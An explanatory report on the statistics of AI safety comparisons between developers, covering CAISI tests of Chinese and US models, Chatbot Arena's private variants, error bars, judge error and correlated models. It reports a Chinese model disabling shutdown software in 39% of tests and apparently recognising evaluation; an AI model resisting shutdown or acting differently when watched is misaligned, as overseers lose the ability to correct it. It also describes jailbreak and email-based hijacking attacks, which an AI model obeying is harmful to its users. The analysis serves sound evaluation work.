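Among the 30 tested models, capability and safety now have a correlation of −0.5. If developer A built all the highly capable models and developer B built the rest, all of B's tested models would be safe, although half of each developer's models are unsafe. No adjustment of the 30 scores can fix this, because B's unsafe models are not in the data. The selection can also make capability look harmful when it actually improves safety. If 12 of the 20 capable models were safe and only 8 of the 20 others, the safe share among tested models would be 60% for the capable ones and 100% for the others.

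Comparing one group's best model with another group's average also creates a gap. Suppose two developers' models both have unsafe rates that average 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of three models from one developer will have a rate of about 16% on average, and the best of ten about 12%. Comparing the best of ten with the other developer's average would show a gap of nearly eight points, even though the two developers' models are equally safe on average.

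### Three DeepSeek models and four US models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. A federal plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, so it picks them for their country and capability. That makes collider bias unlikely, but the results provide little evidence about smaller models.

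According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the US models to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they read, an attack CAISI calls hijacking.

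NIST describes R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so both results compare DeepSeek's best model with a US average, which favours DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's other two models did no better under the jailbreak, DeepSeek's average was between 94% and 100%, or 86 to 92 points above the US average.

The hijacking ratio is harder to interpret because the US rate is so small that a slight change in it would change the ratio considerably. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the original R1 tried to leak login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models. The ratio is about nine, but it would be about 12 if the US rate were 3%.

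The two groups also differed in capability. CAISI published results on eight capability tests for six of the seven models later that year, when it evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The last column shows each model's simple average across those tests.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Released | Average capability result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | August 2025 | 81% |
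| Opus 4 | Anthropic | Closed | May 2025 | 73% |
| V3.1 | DeepSeek | Open | August 2025 | 68% |
| R1-0528 | DeepSeek | Open | May 2025 | 66% |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Open | August 2025 | 65% |
| R1 | DeepSeek | Open | January 2025 | 56% |

The closest match for R1-0528 is gpt-oss, which is about as capable, also has open weights and came out ten weeks later. NIST's summary does not give a separate jailbreak rate for gpt-oss. But if gpt-oss was one of four models that averaged 8%, its rate was at most 32%, because the other three rates cannot be below zero. Its rate would then be at least 62 points lower than R1-0528's, even though both models have open weights and similar capability. Release date does not explain the gap either, since the same 32% limit applies to Opus 4, which Anthropic released within a week of R1-0528.

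There is therefore fairly strong evidence that DeepSeek's models of that time had weaker refusals, at least for this jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models against that technique, in which case the gap would have been smaller with a less familiar one.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objects that CAISI left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, and older US models, such as GPT-3. Hartford, who makes uncensored models himself, overlooks that the US group included gpt-oss, an open-weight model. But his objection is a good one against broader claims about US models. In the hospital-robot study, Meta's Llama models had a higher average violation rate than Alibaba's Qwen models, so a US group of Llama models could have done worse than a Chinese one. Including older US models would also have shown whether DeepSeek was behind on safety or simply at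 an earlier stage.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the broadest claim, saying the evaluation showed why relying on "foreign AI" is dangerous. CAISI had tested three models from one foreign developer, two of them versions of R1.

### GLM-5.2 and Chinese models as a group

In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. The models worked as agents in a simulated office, and the attacker's instructions arrived in an email, a calendar event or a document. CAISI tried four attacker goals.

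It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. The tailored attacks covered only one attacker goal and one route, so this ranking is less certain.

This result contradicts the claim that Chinese models as a group are easy to hijack with known attacks. GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, which CAISI tested in the same way. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have similar capabilities, scoring 91.4% and 90.4% on graduate-level science questions and 75.3% and 73.6% on a software engineering test. Differences in training probably explain much of GLM-5.2's advantage, although it is also at least six weeks newer.

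GLM-5.2's other results were mixed. It refused most malicious hacking requests, even under a public jailbreak, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws, where the instructions were not openly malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models did, but much more often than the US models.

A single statement about Chinese models has to be very vague to cover all of them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that their "behavior and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That may well be true of some of them, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.

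The July tests are worse than the September ones for comparing countries. In July's safeguard tests, every Chinese model had open weights and ran without filters, while every US model was closed and ran with whatever filters its developer had set up. The effects of country, type of weights and filters therefore cannot be separated. The September tests did include a US model with open weights, gpt-oss.

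The models were not matched on capability either. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall capability as equal to that of GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025), but the safeguard tests did not include GPT-5.2. In hacking ability, GLM-5.2 was equal to Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026), which was one of the models tested. Opus 4.6 is therefore a better comparison than the newer GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, though it was also tested with Anthropic's filters.

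CAISI has matched models for other purposes. When it compared the cost of using DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, CAISI (2026) excluded US models that performed much worse or cost much more per token. This left only GPT-5.4 mini, which had a capability score of 749, compared with 800 for V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On this scale, 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of V4 Pro.

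Matching also depends on whose capability tests an analyst trusts. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

### The best attack for each model

In the July hijacking tests, CAISI started with 31 public attacks and picked the most effective one for each combination of model, attacker goal and route, so the models did not all face the same attacks. A real attacker would similarly try several attacks and keep the one that works. Using a single attack for all models would favour any developer that had trained against it.

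This method can exaggerate unsafe rates if testers pick the best attack and measure its success on the same cases. Suppose 30 jailbreaks each work on 10% of requests, and testers try each one on 30 requests. If the results are independent, the best jailbreak will appear to work on about 22% of them by chance. The exaggeration also differs between models, since a model that none of the attacks ever work on will have a measured rate of zero whichever attack testers pick.

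CAISI avoided this problem in the hijacking tests by choosing the attacks on one set of scenarios and measuring them on another. Its test of malicious hacking requests also used the best of 30 public jailbreaks on 30 requests, but CAISI does not describe a separate set of requests for choosing among the jailbreaks. GLM-5.2's low rate on that test is reassuring either way, because choosing jailbreaks on the same requests used to measure them can only make a model look worse.

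### The model or the deployed system

CAISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services. For the security and safeguard tests, it left on the system-level safeguards that the public versions have. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding system-level safeguards. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

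This approach measures what an attacker can get from each model as released. An attacker using GPT-5.5 has to get past OpenAI's filters, but one using GLM-5.2 can download the model and avoid any filters Z.ai runs. Artificial Analysis tests models in a similar way for the same reason. The comparison is also useful to a company choosing between a US service and an open-weight model on its own servers, as long as the company does not plan to add filters.

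If anything, these conditions understate the risk from open weights. CAISI tested only attacks made through prompts, but anyone who has the weights can also alter a model to remove its refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results for open-weight models as a lower bound.

Other questions need other conditions.

| Question | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What can an attacker get from each model as released? | Developer's service, filters on | Tester's server, no filters |
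| Which developer's training produces stronger refusals? | Developer's service, filters off | Tester's server, no filters |
| Which developer's chatbot is safer for the public? | Developer's service, filters on | Developer's service, filters on |

CAISI's safeguard tests answer only the question in the top row, because a closed model's score combines the effects of filters and trained refusals. In the exploit-building tasks, for example, CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before a filter stopped the conversation or the model refused, up to a limit of 300.

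CAISI had much of what it needed to compare trained refusals. Its capability tests used versions of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with system-level safeguards off and trained refusals still in place. If it had also run its safeguard tests on those versions, the difference between the two sets of safeguard-test results would have shown how much the system-level safeguards contributed.

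*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting attacks on a simulated company network. The US models ran without their usual filters in these capability tests, so the results compare how well the models can attack a network. They don't show whether K3's safeguards are weaker than those of the US models on sale.

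Access can also limit which tests are possible. The two institutes assessed K3 before the planned release of its weights, and they could run only some of their tests because of how it was hosted. K3's overall score for hacking ability is based on one benchmark with 41 tasks, while the other models' scores draw on more.

AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's own public service in October. The model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including one involving blackmail. It disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when told explicitly to allow shutdown.

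Fangcun tested a model as DeepSeek serves it, while CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on a server without filters. If Fangcun's results are better than CAISI's, the cause could be DeepSeek's training, filters on its service or differences between the tests. Fangcun also found that V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

Developers can also affect which models are tested by choosing which ones to submit. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' preferences rather than safety. Users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these comparisons and 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer with models on the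 leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers tested many unreleased variants at once on Chatbot Arena and published a score only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic labs tested none.

A variant's score combines its real strength with luck in the votes, so picking the highest score favours variants that are strong, lucky or both. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their figures are inconsistent. One part of the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ.

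Arena is right about the simulation. The best of ten variants is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of 65 points. The best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points requires a standard deviation of only 27 points. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

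But that estimate concerns luck, and new votes do not remove a real difference in strength. Singh and colleagues also ran two small experiments on the live leaderboard. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The difference is about one standard error, which fits Arena's explanation that it was ordinary statistical noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. That difference is about twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real.

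Arena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model. This benefits people who use that model, but it makes the leaderboard a poor way to compare developers if one picks from 27 variants and another submits its only candidate. In one simulation, a weaker model family overtook a stronger one this way.

The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy that benefited a few developers. Arena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer can submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

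A developer could use a public safety benchmark in the same way. Suppose it tests ten variants on 100 prompts each, and every variant has a true unsafe rate of 10%. If the results are independent, the lowest of the ten scores will average below 6%. Chatbot Arena collects new votes after a model's release, which gradually correct for luck, but on a fixed set of safety prompts the released model would keep roughly the same misleadingly low score until someone tested it on new ones.

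### Unequal sampling and access to test prompts

Some models also appeared in far more contests than others. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest daily share for Reka, a smaller developer, was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to improve users' experience.

The dispute over the share of open models is mostly about labels. Arena rejects a figure of about 9% and gives its own of 40.9%, but the 9% covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues list another 29.7% for open-weight models that are not fully open-source, which brings their total to 38.6%.

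Extra contests make a model's score more precise, but they do not raise it directly. The bigger advantage is that developers see the prompts. To estimate the effect of this, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the leaderboard, the version without Arena data beat a Llama model 23.5% of the time, and the version with the most beat it 49.9% of the time. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, so the gain was specific to Arena-style prompts. Arena objects that a language model judged those answers instead of human voters, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be quite different.

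Repeated use of the same private safety test could favour closed models over time. Testers who use a developer's service send it all their prompts, and the developer could learn from them unless an agreement prevents it. The developer of an open-weight model receives nothing when testers run the model on a private server.

### Retired and unreleased models

Chatbot Arena had officially retired 47 models, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests. These included 80% of the closed models and 88% of those with open weights.

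Retirement matters because of the way the leaderboard calculates scores. It gives each model a strength π, and estimates the strengths from the results of all the contests:

probability that model i beats model j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The formula assumes that the kind of prompt stays the same. In one simulation with four models, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one type of task but only 20% of the time on another. The contests gradually shifted from the first type to the second. When the researchers retired D halfway through, D's early losses still counted, but it had no chance to win on the newer tasks. This changed the final order of all four models.

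Unsafe rates depend less on which other models are tested, because each model's rate comes from its own answers. Removing one model doesn't change the other models' rates, but it can change a developer's average, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the GPT family in the hospital-robot study. If testers change the prompts without retesting a model, its old rate is no longer comparable with the new ones.

Outsiders often can't retest old closed models because the developer has shut down the service, but they can still run open-weight models from the same year. A comparison that covers several years of releases may therefore include old open-weight models and only recent closed ones. This could explain a little of the gap between closed and open-weight models in the hospital-robot study, though not the gap between models of the same age.

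Safety comparisons leave out models that developers never release. Suppose a developer trains five models with unsafe rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 50%, and releases only the first two. The released models average 7.5%, while all five average 24%. The 7.5% figure is the right one for users, who can't access the other three models, and withholding unsafe models is a good safety practice. But it makes the developer's training look more reliable at producing safe models than it is.

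Outside evaluators sometimes test a model's capability without publishing comparable safety results. Mythos Preview had the highest score on five of the nine capability benchmarks in CAISI's July assessment, but it does not appear in the security or safeguard tests. Readers who combine the two parts of that assessment could easily attribute Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5's safety results to Mythos Preview, the strongest US model.

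Developers' own risk assessments cover an even more selective set of models. In *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article about Chinese AI, Antipov (2026) counts only nine of 857 releases with a public risk assessment before launch. If developers are more willing to publish good results than bad ones, the models with published assessments will look safer than the rest.

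## How many prompts and how many models does a safety claim need?

A safety comparison has two sample sizes, the number of prompts and the number of models. The number of prompts determines how precisely testers can estimate each model's unsafe rate, which is what a product claim needs. A developer claim also depends on how many of the developer's models they test, and extra prompts cannot make up for too few models.

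### The error in a rate and in a gap

A test's prompts are a sample of all the prompts that testers could have written. A different sample would give a somewhat different unsafe rate, and the standard error (SE) is the typical size of such chance differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for a rate p measured on n independent prompts and for the gap between models A and B:

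SE of a rate = √(p(1 − p)/n)

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the result. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 3 of 30 prompts (10%) and model B to 6 of 30 (20%). These rates have standard errors of 5.5 and 7.3 points, and the gap between them has a standard error of 9.1 points. The 95% interval for the 10-point gap therefore runs from −8 to +28 points, and the test cannot show which model is safer.

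The hospital-robot study has 30 instructions in each of its nine categories, and CAISI's test of malicious hacking requests also used 30. Testers would need about 200 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 10% and 20%.

The comparison becomes more precise if both models answer the same prompts, because some prompts are hard for both. Miller's formula for paired results subtracts the variation that the models share, where r is the correlation between their results across prompts:

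SE of the paired gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

With r = 0.5, the standard error in the example falls from 9.1 to 6.6 points, which is still too large. Even if A's three failures were all among B's six, the models would differ on only three prompts. If the models were equally safe, the same model would do better on all three one time in four.

Rare harms require much larger tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a model that halves the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would have a 22.6% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% would take 4,670 prompts per model.

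Setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate takes fewer prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, its true failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. But a model whose true failure rate is 0.1% would still pass all 520 about 59% of the time. A clean result on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, is therefore good evidence against a 1% failure rate but not against a 0.1% rate.

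### Prompts that come in groups

These formulas assume that the prompts are independent, but many tests include several versions of the same request. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding a term for each pair of prompts in the same group:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here s is the score on a prompt and s̄ is the average score. If prompts in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the added terms are mostly positive and the standard error grows. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller applied the formula to an Anthropic model's results on DROP, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

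A simpler formula gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information, when n prompts come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Kaur's example has 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, which reduces the effective number of prompts to 29% of the total. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote six paraphrases of each of 30 questions and treated the question rather than the paraphrase as the independent unit. If answers to paraphrases of the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 180 prompts would count as about 51 independent prompts.

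Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question five times cuts the variance by just over half, while asking five times as many questions would cut it by four fifths.

Reports do not always make clear whether they counted prompts or responses. Kaur points to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figure is the share of prompts that led to a harmful response. Users see individual responses, but the card does not give enough information to calculate what share of responses were harmful.

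### Error from the judge

Adding prompts does not reduce errors that come from the judge model. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured these errors on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which funded the work. Three judge models scored 141 answers from four AI models, using several wordings of the scoring instructions. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Another 29% came from differences between judges that depended on the particular answer or wording.

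The usual standard error leaves all of this out. In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, it was 53% to 70% smaller than one that also accounted for the judge and the wording.

A larger test can even make the stated confidence interval less reliable. Messing compared scores from one judge and one wording with the average across three judges and five wordings, using data from Chatbot Arena. The usual 95% interval contained that average only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches, and more often with 100. Extra matches narrow the interval around the score from one judge and one wording, which may differ from the average. On AILuminate, using three judges and three wordings would roughly halve the standard error but cost nine times as much.

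This problem affects the gap between two models' unsafe rates less than it affects either rate alone. A judge that is equally strict with every model raises all their unsafe rates, and subtracting one rate from another cancels much of that increase. A judge that is stricter with some models than with others can change their ranking, but Messing does not measure this kind of error separately.

### Why the best score is probably too good

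Picking the best of several variants favours lucky scores, as the dispute over Chatbot Arena showed. Ranking models by score has the same effect, even if every developer submits only one model. The top score is therefore probably better than the model's true score, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on 14 benchmarks, most of which test capability. They repeatedly ranked the models on a random subset of the tasks and measured how far the winner's score on that subset exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the excess down to match the full number of tasks.

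The top scores were too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest overestimate was on a test with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, the overestimate was about 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 new records on that benchmark in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that. Halving the overestimate takes about four times as many tasks.

As a check, Xu and colleagues picked the leader using half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it again on the other half. The first score was too high by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73 points.

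A model's rank interval is the range of places it could plausibly hold in a ranking. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build these intervals by comparing each model with every other on the same items and correcting for the number of comparisons. If model X is one of ten models, and two of the others are significantly better and five significantly worse, X could be anywhere from third to fifth.

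The method used to compute intervals for ranks matters when models are equally good. Neuhof and Benjamini simulated tables with ties and found that ordinary bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the items, contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for their own intervals. Xu and colleagues avoid this weakness by resampling fewer tasks than the benchmark contains.

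On SWE-bench Verified, the two models tied for first place had 80% rank intervals from first to sixth. Xu and colleagues put 13 of the 173 models in the leading group, or 24 when they used 95% intervals.

Even a large test can fail to separate models that rank next to each other. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-examined nine models' published scores on MMLU, whose 14,042 questions far outnumber the prompts in most safety tests. After correcting for all 36 possible pairs, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Those three gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points. Chandrahas had only total scores, and a paired test, which compares models' answers to each question, might have separated more of the models.

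### More prompts do not replace more models

Now suppose testers give 300 prompts to each of three models from one developer and find an average unsafe rate of 30%. If they treat the 900 answers as a single sample, the standard error is 1.5 points. That is correct for a claim about the average of those three models. For a claim about the developer, the three models are a sample of what its methods produce, and the differences between them add a second source of error:

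SE of the developer's mean = √(σ²/M + p(1 − p)/N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true unsafe rates of the developer's models, M is the number of models and N is the total number of prompts. The table uses a σ of 20 points.

| Models | Prompts in total | Error from prompts | Error from models | SE of the developer's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 900 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
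| 6 | 900 | 1.5 | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| 12 | 900 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 6.0 |

Using ten times as many prompts makes almost no difference to the error, while doubling the number of models cuts it by more than a quarter. With three models, the uncertainty is greater than the table shows, because testers must also estimate σ from those same models. A 95% interval therefore has to extend 4.3 standard errors (about 50 points) on each side, instead of 1.96.

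In the hospital-robot study, the spread was close to 20 points for the GPT and Qwen models, but only about 6 for the Claude models. To bring the error from models down to 5 points, testers would need 16 models with a spread (σ) of 20 points, but only two with a spread of 6.

The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Psychologists use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for mistaking a sample for the whole, and *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies it to studies that take a single answer as typical of a model. Judging a developer by three models is the same mistake, with models in place of answers.

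Researchers differ on whether to treat models as a sample. Messing does not, arguing that researchers usually choose their models deliberately and don't want to generalise beyond them. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) treats its eight models as a sample of frontier models, because its question is whether a remedy for cheating would work on others. Each choice suits its purpose. For a developer claim, the models should be treated as a sample, because the claim extends to models that the testers did not include.

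Even the right formula is unreliable with very few models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers with fewer than about five independent models to treat their results as descriptions of those models only. Many developers in the rosters discussed so far have fewer than five models.

Testers often cannot add more models. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, note that studies of public models tend to have small samples because few large models exist. If a developer has released only three models, testers can describe all three precisely and still know little about a fourth.

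### Partial pooling

A developer's own average is unreliable if it has few models, but the average of all developers ignores what makes each one different. Partial pooling combines the two:

estimate = w × developer's own mean + (1 − w) × mean of all developers

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/M)

The new term, τ, is the standard deviation of developers' true averages. The formula leaves out the error from prompts, which is small here. Suppose the average across all developers is 40%, τ is 10 points, σ is 20 points, and one developer's tested models average 20%.

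| Models tested | Weight on the developer's own mean | Estimate for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 31% |
| 12 | 0.75 | 25% |

The estimate for a developer with one model stays close to the general average, because a single good result could easily be a fluke, while the estimate for a developer with 12 models moves most of the way to that developer's own average. This also counters the winner's curse, since extreme averages often come from developers with few models, and those averages are pulled furthest toward the general average.

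*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) shows how pooling can change conclusions. It estimates the effect of cutting an evaluation short in each of nine settings. When the settings were analysed separately, six of the nine estimates were precise enough to count the effect as negligible. After partial pooling, which moved the noisiest estimates the most, all nine were precise enough to do so.

Partial pooling makes a small developer that really does make unusually safe models look more ordinary than it is until it releases more of them. Estimating τ also requires a reasonable number of developers. If τ is estimated to be zero, as the variance between the four open-weight families was in the hospital-robot study, every developer receives the same estimate. Partial pooling also corrects only for chance, so a developer whose tested models are all old or small will still look worse for that reason.

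### Does the developer matter 57.5 times as much as size?

Failure First, a research project on the safety of robots and other embodied AI, compared jailbreak success rates for 21 models from 12 developers. The developer explained 65.3% of the variance in those rates, while model size explained 1.1%. The project concludes that the developer is "57.5 times more predictive" of resistance to jailbreaks than model size.

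The 65.3% is eta-squared, the variation between developers' averages divided by the total variation. It rises automatically as the number of developers approaches the number of models. With 21 developers for 21 models it would be 100%, because each developer's average would be its one model's score. Here 12 developers made the 21 models, so at least three developers have only one model, and each of their averages also equals that model's score.

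Failure First does not report how large a share chance would produce. The following check is an original calculation from its published figures, treating each model as one observation. For k developers and n models, the expected share if developers made no difference at all is

(k − 1)/(n − 1) = (12 − 1)/(21 − 1) = 55%

Random grouping would therefore produce most of the 65.3%. Size is fitted with a single slope, so its expected share by chance is only 1/20, or 5%. Even if neither factor mattered, the developer would appear to explain about 11 times as much as size.

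The standard F test compares the variation between developers with the variation within them, allowing for the number of each:

F = (0.653/11) / (0.347/9) ≈ 1.5

With 11 and 9 degrees of freedom, chance alone gives an F at least this large about a quarter of the time. The result would be significant at the 5% level only if F exceeded about 3.1, which would require developers to explain about 79% of the variance. Omega-squared, a version of eta-squared that corrects for the number of groups, puts the share they explain at about 22%.

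With so few models per developer, the test could easily miss a real difference, so its result does not show that developers are all alike. Wang and colleagues found differences between developers with at least three models each. But 22% is an uncertain estimate, and the 57.5 ratio has no useful meaning.

The size result is also uncertain. Failure First found that each doubling in size lowered the success rate by 0.6 points, with a p-value of 0.64. Those figures imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 2. A 16-fold increase in size is four doublings, so it could still lower the rate by as much as 13 points. Some of the sizes must also be guesses, because the roster includes Anthropic models and Anthropic does not publish their sizes. Errors in the sizes would tend to flatten the estimated slope.

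The project lists several limitations. The sets of prompts differed partly between developers, and some developers had fewer than 50 usable results. The OpenAI group includes models that are not its flagships, which raises its average. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, so its size depends on the definition. Failure First estimates that it would need at least 60 models to detect an effect of two or three points per doubling. It argues that prompt differences alone probably do not explain a share as large as 65.3%, but that argument is much weaker once chance accounts for 55%.

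The figures within developers show why their averages are hard to pin down.

| Developer | Jailbreak success rate by model size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 51.7% (8 billion), 40.7% (120 billion), 15.3% (200 billion) |
| Nvidia | 39.8% (9 billion), 35.9% (12 billion), 40.8% (30 billion) |
| Mistral | 0% (7 billion), 29.5% (123 billion) |

OpenAI's three rates have a standard deviation of about 19 points, close to the 20 in the example above, so their average of 36% has a standard error of about 11 points. That average is 3 points below the average of Nvidia's three rates, which is almost no evidence about which developer trains safer models. Mistral's average is even less informative. Failure First suggests that the small model scored 0% only because it could not understand the attacks.

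### Related models count as less than independent ones

Models in the same family are often alike, so counting each as a separate case can overstate the evidence. The same goes for models built from the same base model, and for small models trained to imitate a larger one (distillation).

The formula for grouped prompts also applies to related models. If the true rates of a developer's three models have a correlation of 0.6 because they share a base, they count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 1.4 independent models. With a σ of 20 points, the standard error of the developer's mean rises from 11.5 to 17 points. Comparisons of model types have the same problem. The hospital-robot study's 46 open-weight models include 17 Llama models, some of them medical versions of others. If the correlation among the 17 were 0.5, they would count as about two independent models.

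No study has established the right correlation for unsafe rates, but several have measured how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In a set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. In this second set, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher when the models shared a developer and another 7.6 points higher when they shared an architecture.

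Models from different developers are not fully independent either. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple classifiers to read 15 open-weight models' verdicts on true and false claims from the models' internal activity. Errors correlated at 0.36 on average within families and 0.26 across them, or 0.42 and 0.35 with a second type of classifier. Most of the correlation therefore remained across families.

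Correlated errors limit what testers can gain by adding more judge models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to label how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine carried as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges could carry as much information as more than 2.6 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

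These studies concern errors on questions with agreed answers, and the correlation between two developers' unsafe rates could be higher or lower. Shared errors on individual prompts can help a comparison of two models, since pairing their responses by prompt removes those errors. Shared errors are a problem when an analyst counts each model as independent evidence about a developer or a type of model.

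Testers can account for relationships between models that they know about, but developers do not always disclose them. Kim and colleagues found one model from Google and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

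## Do different safety tests rank models the same way?

Testing more prompts and models makes a score more precise. But most overall safety scores combine several tests, so the ranking also depends on which tests are included and how much each one counts.

### How weights can choose the winner

An overall score, or index, is a weighted average of test results, just as a pooled unsafe rate is a weighted average of subgroup rates. With two tests and a weight of w on the first:

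index = w × unsafe rate on test 1 + (1 − w) × unsafe rate on test 2

In this invented example, test 1 measures how often jailbreaks succeed against models. Test 2 measures how often models follow instructions an attacker has hidden in an email.

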